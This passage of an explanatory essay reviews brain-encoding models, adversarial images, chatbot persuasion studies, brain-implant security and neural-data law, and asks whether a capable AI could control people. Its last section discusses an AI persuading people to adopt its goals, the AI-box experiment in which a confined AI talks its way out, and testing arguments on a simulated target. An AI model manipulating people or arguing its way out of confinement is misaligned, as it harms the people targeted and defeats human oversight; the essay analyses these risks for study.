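The pictures designed to raise amygdala activity raised it more than the neutral photographs did, but no more than the best ordinary photographs. The pictures designed to lower activity had no statistically significant effect, although ordinary photographs predicted to produce low activity did. The designed "high" pictures mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as broad, toothy smiles, and the "low" ones showed buildings and vehicles. Someone who wants to excite a stranger's amygdala can therefore do about as well with a photograph of a smiling face. The volunteers' only task was to press a button when a picture repeated, so the study doesn't show whether they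 felt any different.

Pictures tailored to one person might work better. Chen and colleagues' models predicted that one volunteer's face area would respond most to pictures of young children and another's to pictures of groups of adults. They also cite their earlier finding that tailored images produced stronger responses in some visual areas than images designed for people in general. But tailoring requires scans of the target, or at least of someone whose brain responds similarly.

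*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two-second videos. Its program writes descriptions of possible scenes, has an image generator draw them, and scores each picture with an encoding model. It keeps the best 30%, mixes their features, makes random changes and repeats. Then it animates the best picture and searches for the best movements in the same way.

Tang and colleagues started with a picture of two plasticine discs and had a program turn it into videos aimed at particular brain areas. For an area that responds to social interaction, the program gave the discs face-like features and made them move together. For an area that responds to motion, it mostly made them slide and shake. These results are sensible, but they rest on a model's predictions of brain responses. Nobody in the study watched the videos in a scanner, and the team says such tests are still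 necessary.

### Predicting the responses of strangers

An encoding model would be more useful to a manipulator if it worked on people who had never been in a scanner. Meta's TRIBE v2 is a step towards this. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories, then tested it on recordings of 695 other people.

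TRIBE v2 predicts the average response of a group better than the responses of its members. In the group with the clearest data, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response. A typical member's own scan correlated about half as well with that average, because a single scan contains so much noise. Adjusting the model with up to an hour of a person's scans improved its predictions for that person. Accuracy was still rising with more training data, so later versions will probably be better.

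The team compared TRIBE v2's predictions with real scans but did not use the model to design anything. The model also treats people as passive viewers and does not predict what they will do. *NeuroWorld* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that it uses later parts of a film to predict the response to earlier parts. That would be a problem for predicting someone's response to a live conversation, but not for testing a finished advertisement.

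### Altered images and human judgement

None of these teams tested whether their pictures, videos or sentences changed people's judgements. Other researchers have tested this, without any brain data, using images altered to fool image-recognition programs. A change that people barely notice can make such a program mistake a panda for a gibbon.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes a test of whether such changes also mislead people. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels. Changes designed to fool several programs made people choose the wrong label more often, even when the right one was among the choices. The same changes caused fewer errors when the researchers turned them upside down before adding them to the picture, so the added noise alone does not explain the effect.

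The effect also occurs when people are not rushed. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues at Google DeepMind let people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of the same photograph, and asked which looked more like a cat. Slightly more often than chance, people chose the version altered to make programs classify it as a cat. This happened even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a 256-step brightness scale.

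Also in 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo produced stronger effects. They designed changes to pictures using a program they had trained not to be fooled by such changes. People who saw the altered pictures often named the object the team had chosen instead of the real one. The changes were still fairly small, so people's perception is less stable than researchers used to think.

On the four-degree scale of influence, these changes count as biasing a judgement, and in the strongest cases they come close to directing it. But the volunteers were judging what was in a picture and had no reason to care about the answer. Changing that kind of judgement is very different from changing how someone votes.

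### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and change its approach if an argument fails. The largest experiments on how well this persuades people, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, involved almost 77,000 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had not heard the arguments.

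The most persuasive setup moved people by an average of 15.9 points on the agreement scale, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. This doesn't mean that 16% of people changed sides. Someone who moved 16 points, from 30 to 46, would still disagree.

The experiments also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- **Training.** Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.
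- **Information.** Telling a model to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible increased the effect by 27% over a basic instruction to persuade. Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive.
- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person, or training it to use such information, added only about 0.4 points on average.
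- **Conversation.** Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message written by one.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate. This doesn't prove that false claims are more convincing than true ones, because a model that has to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

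In the conversations that the team followed up, between 36 and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Thomas Costello and colleagues found a more lasting change in 2024, when they had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. One possible reason is that the model responded to each person's own evidence and, in most cases, was arguing for the truth.

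Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have firm views. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) pooled 59 experiments on American political advertisements and found an average effect of 0.7 percentage points on which candidate people said they would vote for. The two measures are different, but the chatbots seem to have been considerably more persuasive than the advertisements.

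In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than with a human (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without those facts, GPT-4 had no significant advantage. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' result on personalisation. Hackenburg's experiments are probably a better guide to the average effect, because they were many times bigger and Salvi's estimate is very uncertain.

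Most of these studies measured what people said rather than what they did. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour with a quiz in which people earned money for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose the answer it argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for human persuaders, who were also paid for success. The model also did better than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

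The effects are likely to be smaller outside experiments. The researchers paid people to take part, and many would otherwise have left the chat after the first message. Voters also hear from the other side, whose chatbots may be just as persuasive. On the other hand, the conversations in these studies were short, and the models were weaker than those available now.

### What brain data would add

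Companies that want to influence people already have a lot of data on what people do. For example, a website might show two versions of an advertisement to 100,000 people each and get 2,000 clicks on the first and 2,200 on the second. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in 500 such tests. The test is cheap and directly measures the clicks the advertiser cares about, while a brain scan would measure something that may or may not lead to a click.

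Ordinary data also reveal quite a lot about individuals. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell estimated people's personalities from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers to a questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgements. Personality estimates from brain scans have been much less accurate.

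Brain data can still be useful, especially before a product or message has reached the public. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, cite studies in which activity in a small group's reward areas helped predict which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. The brain data added information beyond what the participants said they liked. These studies used real scans, which are expensive, so a model that could predict the scans would be valuable if the predicted scans worked as well as real ones.

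Sahu and Pandey tested this with 48 popular YouTube videos. They used a TRIBE model to predict how strongly the cortex would respond in each second of the first minute, then compared these predictions with YouTube's record of which moments people replayed most. After they adjusted for people's tendency to replay certain parts of any video, the correlation was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The correlation between the soundtrack's loudness and replays was similar, at 0.04.

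A more flexible method reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a version that ignored the predicted brain activity, because it had learned the typical shape of a replay curve. With a stricter correction, the method's predictions matched a video's own replay curve no better than they matched another video's.

The test could not rule out a correlation of about 0.1, and it covered only the cortex, while an important part of the reward system lies deeper. People can also replay a moment without being persuaded by it. Even so, anyone who sells predicted brain responses as a guide to audience behaviour should have to show that they predict it better than such simple measures do.

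A manipulator could instead measure the target's own responses and adjust the pictures to suit them. *MindPilot* (2026) aims to make this kind of adjustment by using EEG to guide an image generator. The target would have to wear electrodes, and the results on personalisation suggest that the gain might be small. Hackenburg and colleagues' models often had information about what a person thought about an issue and why, but this added less than half a point to an effect that could reach 16. A recording of someone's brain would have to reveal something much more useful than their own explanation of their views to be worth the trouble.

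## Getting access to a person's brain: surgery, device security and law

Recording or stimulating a brain requires a device in or on the head, whereas words and pictures can influence anyone who pays attention to them. Few people have an implant, and most who do accepted it because they were seriously ill. Many more could wear a headset, but it reveals much less than an implant.

### Who has a device now

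In 2025 Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had taken part in trials of implanted BCIs by the end of 2023. Silverman writes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink now reports more than 30 participants of its own. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company start its first pivotal trial, called LINK. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

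Neuralink's implant records brain activity related to intended movements, and the company's software turns it into computer commands. Neuralink also collects the data as the trial's sponsor. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that other developers are also moving from small early studies to pivotal trials. But the number of people worldwide with implanted brain-computer interfaces is probably still in the hundreds.

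Far more people have DBS. Andres Lozano and colleagues estimated in 2019 that more than 160,000 people had it, about one in 50,000, and the number has grown since. Older generators only stimulate. Some newer ones also record the combined activity of neurons near the lead and adjust the current in response. The FDA approved this adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease in 2025. Doctors choose the settings and download the recordings, and some manufacturers store copies. Alexander describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company Cortec, both stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and let him control a computer.

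Nobody seems to have a reliable count of people who use consumer headsets. InteraXon, which makes a meditation headband called Muse, has claimed hundreds of thousands of users. Most headsets record EEG from a few electrodes and can't stimulate the brain. The data usually go to a phone and then to the company. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for stricter rules, examined the policies of 30 such companies and found that two-thirds had policies that allowed sharing data with third parties.

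Some employers also use these devices. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes SmartCap headbands, which monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. A Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home after sensors in their hats triggered warnings. Emotiv, a San Francisco headset maker, says the software company SAP used its technology to personalise training and Dell used it to personalise breaks. Emotiv describes both projects as experiments and says it opposes covert or coercive monitoring.

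Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, told LAist that brain data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. But a worker who believes her boss can read her thoughts may try not to think about joining a union, even if her headset can detect only fatigue.

### Surgery, training and consent

Implanting a DBS lead is routine brain surgery, but it carries risks of bleeding and infection. Ludvic Zrinzo and colleagues reviewed published results in 2012 and found that 2.1% of patients had bleeding in the brain that caused symptoms, and 1.1% had bleeding that led to permanent disability or death. Surgeons sometimes have to remove the device to treat an infection.

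BrainGate's first 14 volunteers did better, as none of them died or became permanently more disabled because of the device. They did have six serious problems related to it over a combined 33 years with their implants. These results don't show that BrainGate's operation is safer, because even if each person had a 1.1% risk of death or permanent disability, there would be an 86% chance that all 14 would avoid both.

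Suppose a government ordered DBS-style implants for a million healthy people. At the rate Zrinzo and colleagues found, bleeding would kill or permanently disable

1,000,000 × 0.011 = 11,000 people

If 500 surgical teams each operated on two people a day, 250 days a year, the programme would take four years. Younger patients and better surgical robots might reduce the harm and the time, but the programme would be very hard to keep secret.

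The government would then have to adjust each device to its user. Pat Bennett spent about 100 hours training her speech decoder, though newer ones need much less. Doctors often need several visits to find good settings for deep brain stimulation, and they rely on the patient to report how each setting feels.

Scanning doesn't require surgery, and the fMRI story decoder now needs only about an hour of training data per person. A thousand scanners running 12 hours a day could collect that much from a million people in under three months. But to decode a person's brain activity after that, the government would have to put them back in a scanner and get them to lie still.

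In a medical trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan and volunteers can withdraw. But a person who benefits from an implant may come to depend on whoever maintains it. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device although she badly wanted to keep it. An organisation that could threaten to remove such an implant would have some power over its user without changing her brain activity.

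### The security of wireless implants

Doctors adjust most modern brain implants by radio, so changing a setting doesn't require another operation. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues warned that an attacker could use this connection to change a patient's stimulation, which they called "brainjacking". *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, warns that a compromised device could also leak brain recordings. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues found in laboratory tests that a widely used stimulator did not adequately protect its wireless connection.

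Nobody appears to have documented an attack on a patient with a brain implant. An attack could have gone unnoticed, because a doctor might mistake its effects for a device fault or a worsening of the illness. Judging by the known effects of DBS, an attacker could bring back a patient's symptoms, cause pain or disturb his mood. Such an attack could be very dangerous, and threatening one might be enough for blackmail, but it would not let the attacker choose what the patient does.

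Since 2023, companies that want to sell a new connected medical device in the United States have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. Implants can last for many years, so some patients have devices that predate this rule. Repairs can also be slow because some require a clinic visit, as did a security update the FDA approved in 2017 for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

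Tyler Schroder and colleagues at Yale (2025) recommend that BCIs encrypt their data, check who is connecting and whether an update is genuine, and let users turn off the wireless connection when they don't need it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also recommends decoding brain activity on the device itself and keeping a record of software changes that independent experts can inspect. Doctors should be able to restore an earlier version if an update causes problems. Designers have to balance these protections against the chance that an unfamiliar doctor will need to change the settings quickly in an emergency.

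Encryption doesn't protect a user from people who have permission to see the data. In Ohio, police got a search warrant for data from Ross Compton's pacemaker, and prosecutors used the data to charge him with burning down his own house. Police could presumably seek a warrant for recordings from a brain implant too.

### Laws on neural data and manipulation

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought an Emotiv headset and sued the company over how it stored and used his brain data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to assess the device. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has a similar law, according to heise online's *Consumer protection*.

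In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns against using brain data to monitor workers' productivity. It is not binding, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

In the United States, most of the law comes from the states. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists laws in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a bill in September 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. California lets people limit a business's use of their neural data to what the business reasonably needs to provide the product or service they requested,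 as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains. Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) instead recognises rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity.

State laws define neural data differently. California's definition covers signals from the whole nervous system, while Connecticut's covers only those from the brain and spinal cord. Meta sells a wristband that picks up electrical signals from muscles, so the wristband's data could count as neural in California but not in Connecticut.

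Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) argues that even a broad definition would not protect the mind, because companies can infer so much about people's mental lives from other data. California's definition explicitly excludes such inferences. Delaware's law partly addresses his objection. From January 2027, it will treat an inference from other data as sensitive if someone uses it to reveal a sensitive category of information, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

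Old recordings may also become more revealing as decoders improve, a concern Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, raised with KFF Health News. Deleting data early would reduce this risk. California's SB 44 would have required companies to delete BCI data once the data had served its purpose (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 44 (Umberg)*, 2025), but the bill failed in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*).

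The California law printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), which the governor signed in September, bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to collect neural data or infer emotions. It makes exceptions for safety and for some federal defence and aviation work. The safety exception probably still allows headbands that check whether a driver is falling asleep, which is one of the main uses of brain monitoring at work. An Illinois bill described in Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) would stop health insurers from using neural data to decide whom to cover, with limited exceptions.

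Federal law offers less protection. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that the main health privacy law covers brain data from medical care but not most data from consumer headsets. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive companies, but only case by case. Three senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025, which would order the commission to study the subject. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

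These laws mostly concern collecting and sharing data. The European Union's AI Act also covers influence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The law's introductory text mentions brain-computer interfaces as a possible means of such manipulation. An advertiser who used an encoding model to sell slightly more chocolate would probably not break this rule, because the harm would be too small.

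### Whether people need new "neurorights"

In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights concerning neurotechnology. Cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use it, mental privacy would protect their brain data, mental integrity would protect them from harmful interference with the brain, and psychological continuity would protect them from unwanted changes to their personality. Supporters argue that lawmakers did not anticipate these dangers when they wrote older laws, and that a specific right makes it clearer to companies and judges what is forbidden.

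Critics such as the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz reply that many of the proposed rights are vague and that human rights law already protects privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought. International law allows no exceptions to freedom of thought, so a new right with exceptions could protect people less. But courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought covers, so it is unclear, for example, whether an employer who requires workers to wear EEG headbands would violate it.

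The few court cases give some support to both sides. India's Supreme Court banned forced brain tests in 2010 under the existing right against self-incrimination. Chile's court relied on both the new protection for brain activity and the older right to privacy. For someone whose headset company is selling her data, the name of the right probably matters less than whether she can get the data deleted and whether the company faces a penalty large enough to stop the sales.

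### What law cannot stop

All these protections depend on officials and courts that are willing to enforce them, sometimes against their own government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government can also break its own laws in secret. During MKUltra, CIA-funded researchers gave LSD to inmates at a federal hospital for drug addicts in Kentucky. The Soviet Union confined political dissidents in psychiatric hospitals and forced some to take powerful drugs.

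Prisoners are especially vulnerable because guards control where they go and whom they can talk to. A prisoner could refuse to help train a decoder, but guards could punish him until he gave in. Drugs and electrical stimulation work without his cooperation. The state could disturb his thinking or cause him great suffering, even though no known method would make him adopt its goals.

Other countries can do little except publicise the abuse, impose sanctions or restrict exports. In December 2021 the United States restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes, partly because of what it called "purported brain-control weaponry". It published no evidence that such a weapon works. Export controls may make foreign equipment harder to get, but they can't stop a government from using devices made in its own country.

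## Whether brain access would give a capable AI power over people

Some people who study AI risk expect that a machine far more intelligent than any human could make people adopt its goals, perhaps just by talking to them. Others think the brain is too unpredictable for any intelligence to control. Nobody can settle this by experiment yet, so both sides argue from physics, neuroscience and computer security.

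People mean different things by an AI "hacking" a person. *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) distinguishes three. The AI might get someone to do one specific thing, change what the person values, or destroy the person's independence so completely that they become an extension of the AI. People already do the first to each other every day, as when a caller who claims to be from the bank gets a pensioner to transfer her savings. That doesn't show that a person or an AI can do the other two.

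### The argument for control

The argument has three premises:

1. A brain is a physical system, so what a person does depends on the brain's state and on what reaches it. Evolution did not prepare it for an attacker much more intelligent than a human.
2. A far more capable mind could build a much better model of a brain than neuroscientists have.
3. With a good enough model, it could find words, pictures or patterns of stimulation that would make the person do what it wanted.

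If all three are true, any contact with people would give such an AI power over them. A brain device would give it more power, because the AI could see the effect of each attempt and adjust the next one.

Supporters of the idea that a capable AI could control people often compare the brain to insecure software. A skilled hacker looks for a weakness that the designers overlooked and doesn't need to persuade the computer of anything. On this view, stubbornness is poor protection because an attacker can predict it. A man who is certain that nobody can persuade him may decide that it is safe to keep talking to the AI, which may be all the AI needs. In the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded some people to let him out, but he did not publish the transcripts, so others can't judge how he did it.

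### Whether brains are easy to attack

Few neuroscientists would dispute that the brain is a physical system, and the success of swindlers and cults shows that it has weaknesses. *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives the newer example of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and damaged their own lives. The essay accepts that these people were probably more mentally ill than average, and it does not show that anyone chose their delusions for them. The cases are therefore better evidence that a chatbot can disturb someone than that it can steer them.

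An attack on brains would be harder to repeat than an attack on software. Millions of computers run identical copies of a program, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the rest until someone repairs the flaw. Each brain is different, and people who see a neighbour fall for a trick become harder to fool.

People have also always lived among others who wanted to deceive them. A comment on the essay argues that evolution has therefore already improved human persuasion a great deal, and guesses that AI will surpass people in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, already describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive by text than expert humans. The systems changed people's views on policy and how much they gave to charity. Any defences people have evolved against one another don't seem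 to stop AI from persuading them somewhat better than a human can.

The brain is better protected against physical interference. For The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust asked 14 experts on complex systems whether anyone could control it. Several stressed that the brain constantly corrects itself. One of them studies the nerve cells that control crustaceans' stomachs, and these cells keep functioning through temperature changes of more than 20 degrees Celsius. The roughly 40,000 neurons that control a human heart are even more robust, because they can keep working for a decade or more after the heart is transplanted (Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014)).

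Most of Rust's experts were hopeful about influencing the brain, but they were thinking of treatment. A doctor trying to end a seizure is pushing the brain back towards a state it tends to return to anyway. The mechanisms that return it to that state would work against someone trying to push it into an unfamiliar one. They give much less protection against a convincing lie, since a brain is working normally when it believes one.

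### How much a person reveals and takes in

One objection is that too little information passes in and out of a person for an AI to work with. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess what comes next. That gives

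10 keystrokes per second × 1 bit per keystroke = 10 bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found similar rates, about 10 bits a second, in many other activities. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Speech carries information at about the same rate in 17 languages, roughly 39 bits a second, because faster languages convey less in each syllable.

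Now suppose that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds just one bit. Learning them all from a person's behaviour, at 10 bits a second, would take at least

10¹⁴ / 10 = 10¹³ seconds ≈ 320,000 years

No amount of intelligence would let an AI reconstruct someone's brain from their chat history, but it may not need to do that to predict their behavior. A wife can often predict how her husband will react to bad news without measuring his brain. An AI would start with a great deal of knowledge about people in general and would only have to learn how a particular person differs. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of a million.

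The estimate of 10 bits a second may also be too low. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that it applies to deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of the information. An AI with a camera could use some of this information, such as a person's expression or where they look.

A brain implant could reveal even more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that thousands more electrodes would not let people communicate thousands of times faster, because a user still has to form a thought, choose it and confirm that it is what they want to express. This is a good argument against some of the promises implant companies make, but this limit would do little to protect people from a manipulator, who has no reason to wait for the user's confirmation. Jiang expects better implants to pick up fatigue, emotion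 and actions that a person is preparing but may never carry out, so such an implant might be more useful for spying on its owner than for talking to them.

How much an implant can record depends mostly on present tools. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) opens with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that no law of physics rules out instruments small enough to sit among the neurons and record their activity. But such instruments are hard to build, and the most neurons recorded at once in a human is still a few hundred.

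Putting information into a brain is harder than reading it out. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern of activity copied from one pianist would not suit another person's hands, muscles and habits. The learner would still have to practise, though stimulation might speed this up. Jiang leaves open whether someone could write purely factual knowledge into a brain, so the argument doesn't rule out planting a belief.

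A small amount of information can also have a large effect. "Your daughter is in hospital" carries a few dozen bits, and a man who hears it will probably leave work at once. He reacts this way because he already loves his daughter, and there may be no sentence of any length that would make him stop. A manipulator limited to words can produce strong reactions, but has to rely on what the person already wants and believes.

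### Chaos

A second objection is that the brain may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. If an error doubles every *τ* seconds, a forecast fails after roughly

*τ* × log₂(1 / initial error)

seconds, where the initial error is a fraction of the system's full range. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) puts *τ* at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during an epileptic seizure. At 0.4 seconds, a measurement accurate to one part in a million would allow a forecast of about eight seconds. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate would add only four seconds.

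Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, conclude that even a mind with unlimited computing power could not predict some human behaviour, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts describes tasks like predicting this behaviour as having a low "skill ceiling", meaning that extra intelligence soon stops helping. If the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms enough to affect behaviour, the limit comes from physics, and a better scanner will not remove it.

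It is unclear whether healthy brains behave chaotically. Single neurons and small networks can be chaotic or regular, and can switch between the two. Some studies have found signs of chaos in ordinary EEG recordings, but others have shown that random noise can produce the same signs. In rabbits, activity in the brain area that processes smell is chaotic until the animal smells something familiar, then settles into a regular rhythm. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a theoretical analysis in which two neuroscientists calculated that chaos could help the brain estimate probabilities.

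AI Impacts concludes that completely controlling a brain would require correcting it more than once a second, in some places at a microscopic scale. No headset comes close to that, and neither does a deep brain stimulation lead, which affects hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could ever completely control a person through their brain.

Chaos in the brain is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could influence someone than to doubt that it could predict exactly what they will do. Heninger and Johnson accept that the general pattern of a chaotic system is sometimes predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can forecast the weather in Madrid on a particular day next July, but it will probably be hot. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what a woman will say at breakfast on Monday, but her colleagues can be fairly sure that she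 will come to work. A swindler who lives off a lonely widower doesn't need to know what the widower will be thinking at noon on Thursday, only that he will keep sending money.

Critics of their essay add that a controller can steer a person without predicting far ahead, just as a good pinball player can keep the ball in play by reacting to it without knowing where it will be in a minute. Chaos can even help, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. But the controller has to keep observing the person and know which push to give. If contact breaks, the effect soon disappears, and friends or relatives who see the person every day can influence them in the opposite direction.

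Speed is probably the best argument that a brain device would add to the influence an AI could have through conversation, since an implant can record and stimulate many times a second. But the implant would have to sense and affect the right things, and existing implants are far too crude to do that for beliefs or goals.

In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Rust calls systems like the brain "exceedingly hard to control". Rust points to the history of weather control as a warning. In 1947 American researchers dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The storm then turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia. Meteorologists later found signs that it had begun to turn before the experiment, so the researchers could not tell what their intervention had done.

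One of Rust's experts suggests a less direct approach. In a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, changing one of the three constants can remove the chaos without anyone directing the air from moment to moment. Neuromodulators such as dopamine may do something similar by changing how easily activity flows through a brain area. A drug or stimulator that acted on them could make a person calmer or more impulsive for months, but it could not determine what the person did as a result.

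### Computing power and differences between people

Simulating a brain may take too much computing power, which would prevent an AI from trying out thousands of messages on a copy of someone before choosing one. A crude simulation might update 100 trillion synapses ten times a second, which is 10¹⁵ updates. The largest supercomputers can do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each update took one operation, testing a million messages that each last a minute would take

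(10⁶ × 60 × 10¹⁵) / 10¹⁸ = 60,000 seconds ≈ 17 hours

If the simulation also had to follow molecules inside each cell, and this took a million times as much computation, the same test would take about 1,900 years. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary. Computers will improve, so this limit is not permanent. The lack of data is a more serious problem, because no one can measure the synapses of a living person to put into the simulation.

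Some sceptics appeal instead to complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work problems require, which has identified many problems that probably have no fast method that always gives the exact answer. *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that such results concern fully general solutions and are weak evidence of what an AI can do in practice. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of towns is one of these problems, but delivery companies only need good routes, which they find every morning, and a manipulator would not need the best possible message either.

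An AI may not need to simulate a person's neurons to find arguments that would persuade them. Language models already imitate how people write and argue without any model of the brain. An AI could use one to imitate its target, test different arguments on the imitation and keep the most effective ones. Whether those arguments worked on the real person would depend on how close the imitation was, and information about the individual has so far made AI models only slightly more persuasive.

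Differences between people matter most to an attacker who wants to act on particular neurons. The same neuron does different things in different people, so the attacker would need a separate model of every target. People are much more alike in what they want. Most care about money, affection and the safety of their children, which is why a swindler can use the same story on hundreds of victims.

### Whether an effective message exists

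Even a perfect model of a person's brain would not guarantee that an AI could control them. An engineer who fully understands a safe may conclude that nobody can open it without a drill. Similarly, there may be no short message that would make a contented person kill themselves, in which case even a more intelligent AI could not find one.

Sceptics also point out that even a brilliant chess program would lose to an ordinary player if it started with too few pieces. However, a version of the program Leela trained for such handicaps often beats strong players in fast games after starting without its queen. Intelligence can make up for some large disadvantages but not all, and nobody knows how large a disadvantage it is for an AI to have only words to influence people.

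Many people who worry about persuasive AI don't claim that it could have unlimited control over people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser because of invented evidence. According to the paper, an AI probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

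### Whether AI will speed up neuroscience

Many of these limits come from today's tools, and AI could help people build better ones. It has already made tracing neurons much cheaper and greatly improved speech decoders. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* gives an earlier example from 2016, when a team led from Switzerland got a paralysed monkey walking again with an implant that stimulated its spinal cord. The essay credits the software that decoded the monkey's brain activity rather than a better electrode. Dario Amodei, a co-author of Marblestone's who now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

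Some of the work will be hard to hurry. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that scientists often can't deduce how a treatment will affect a whole body, even if they understand each molecule, and have to run a trial and wait. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a new implant, and eight of those years go on surgery, healing and watching for long-term effects. If AI does the remaining two years of work 100 times faster, the total will be

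8 + 2/100 = 8.02 years

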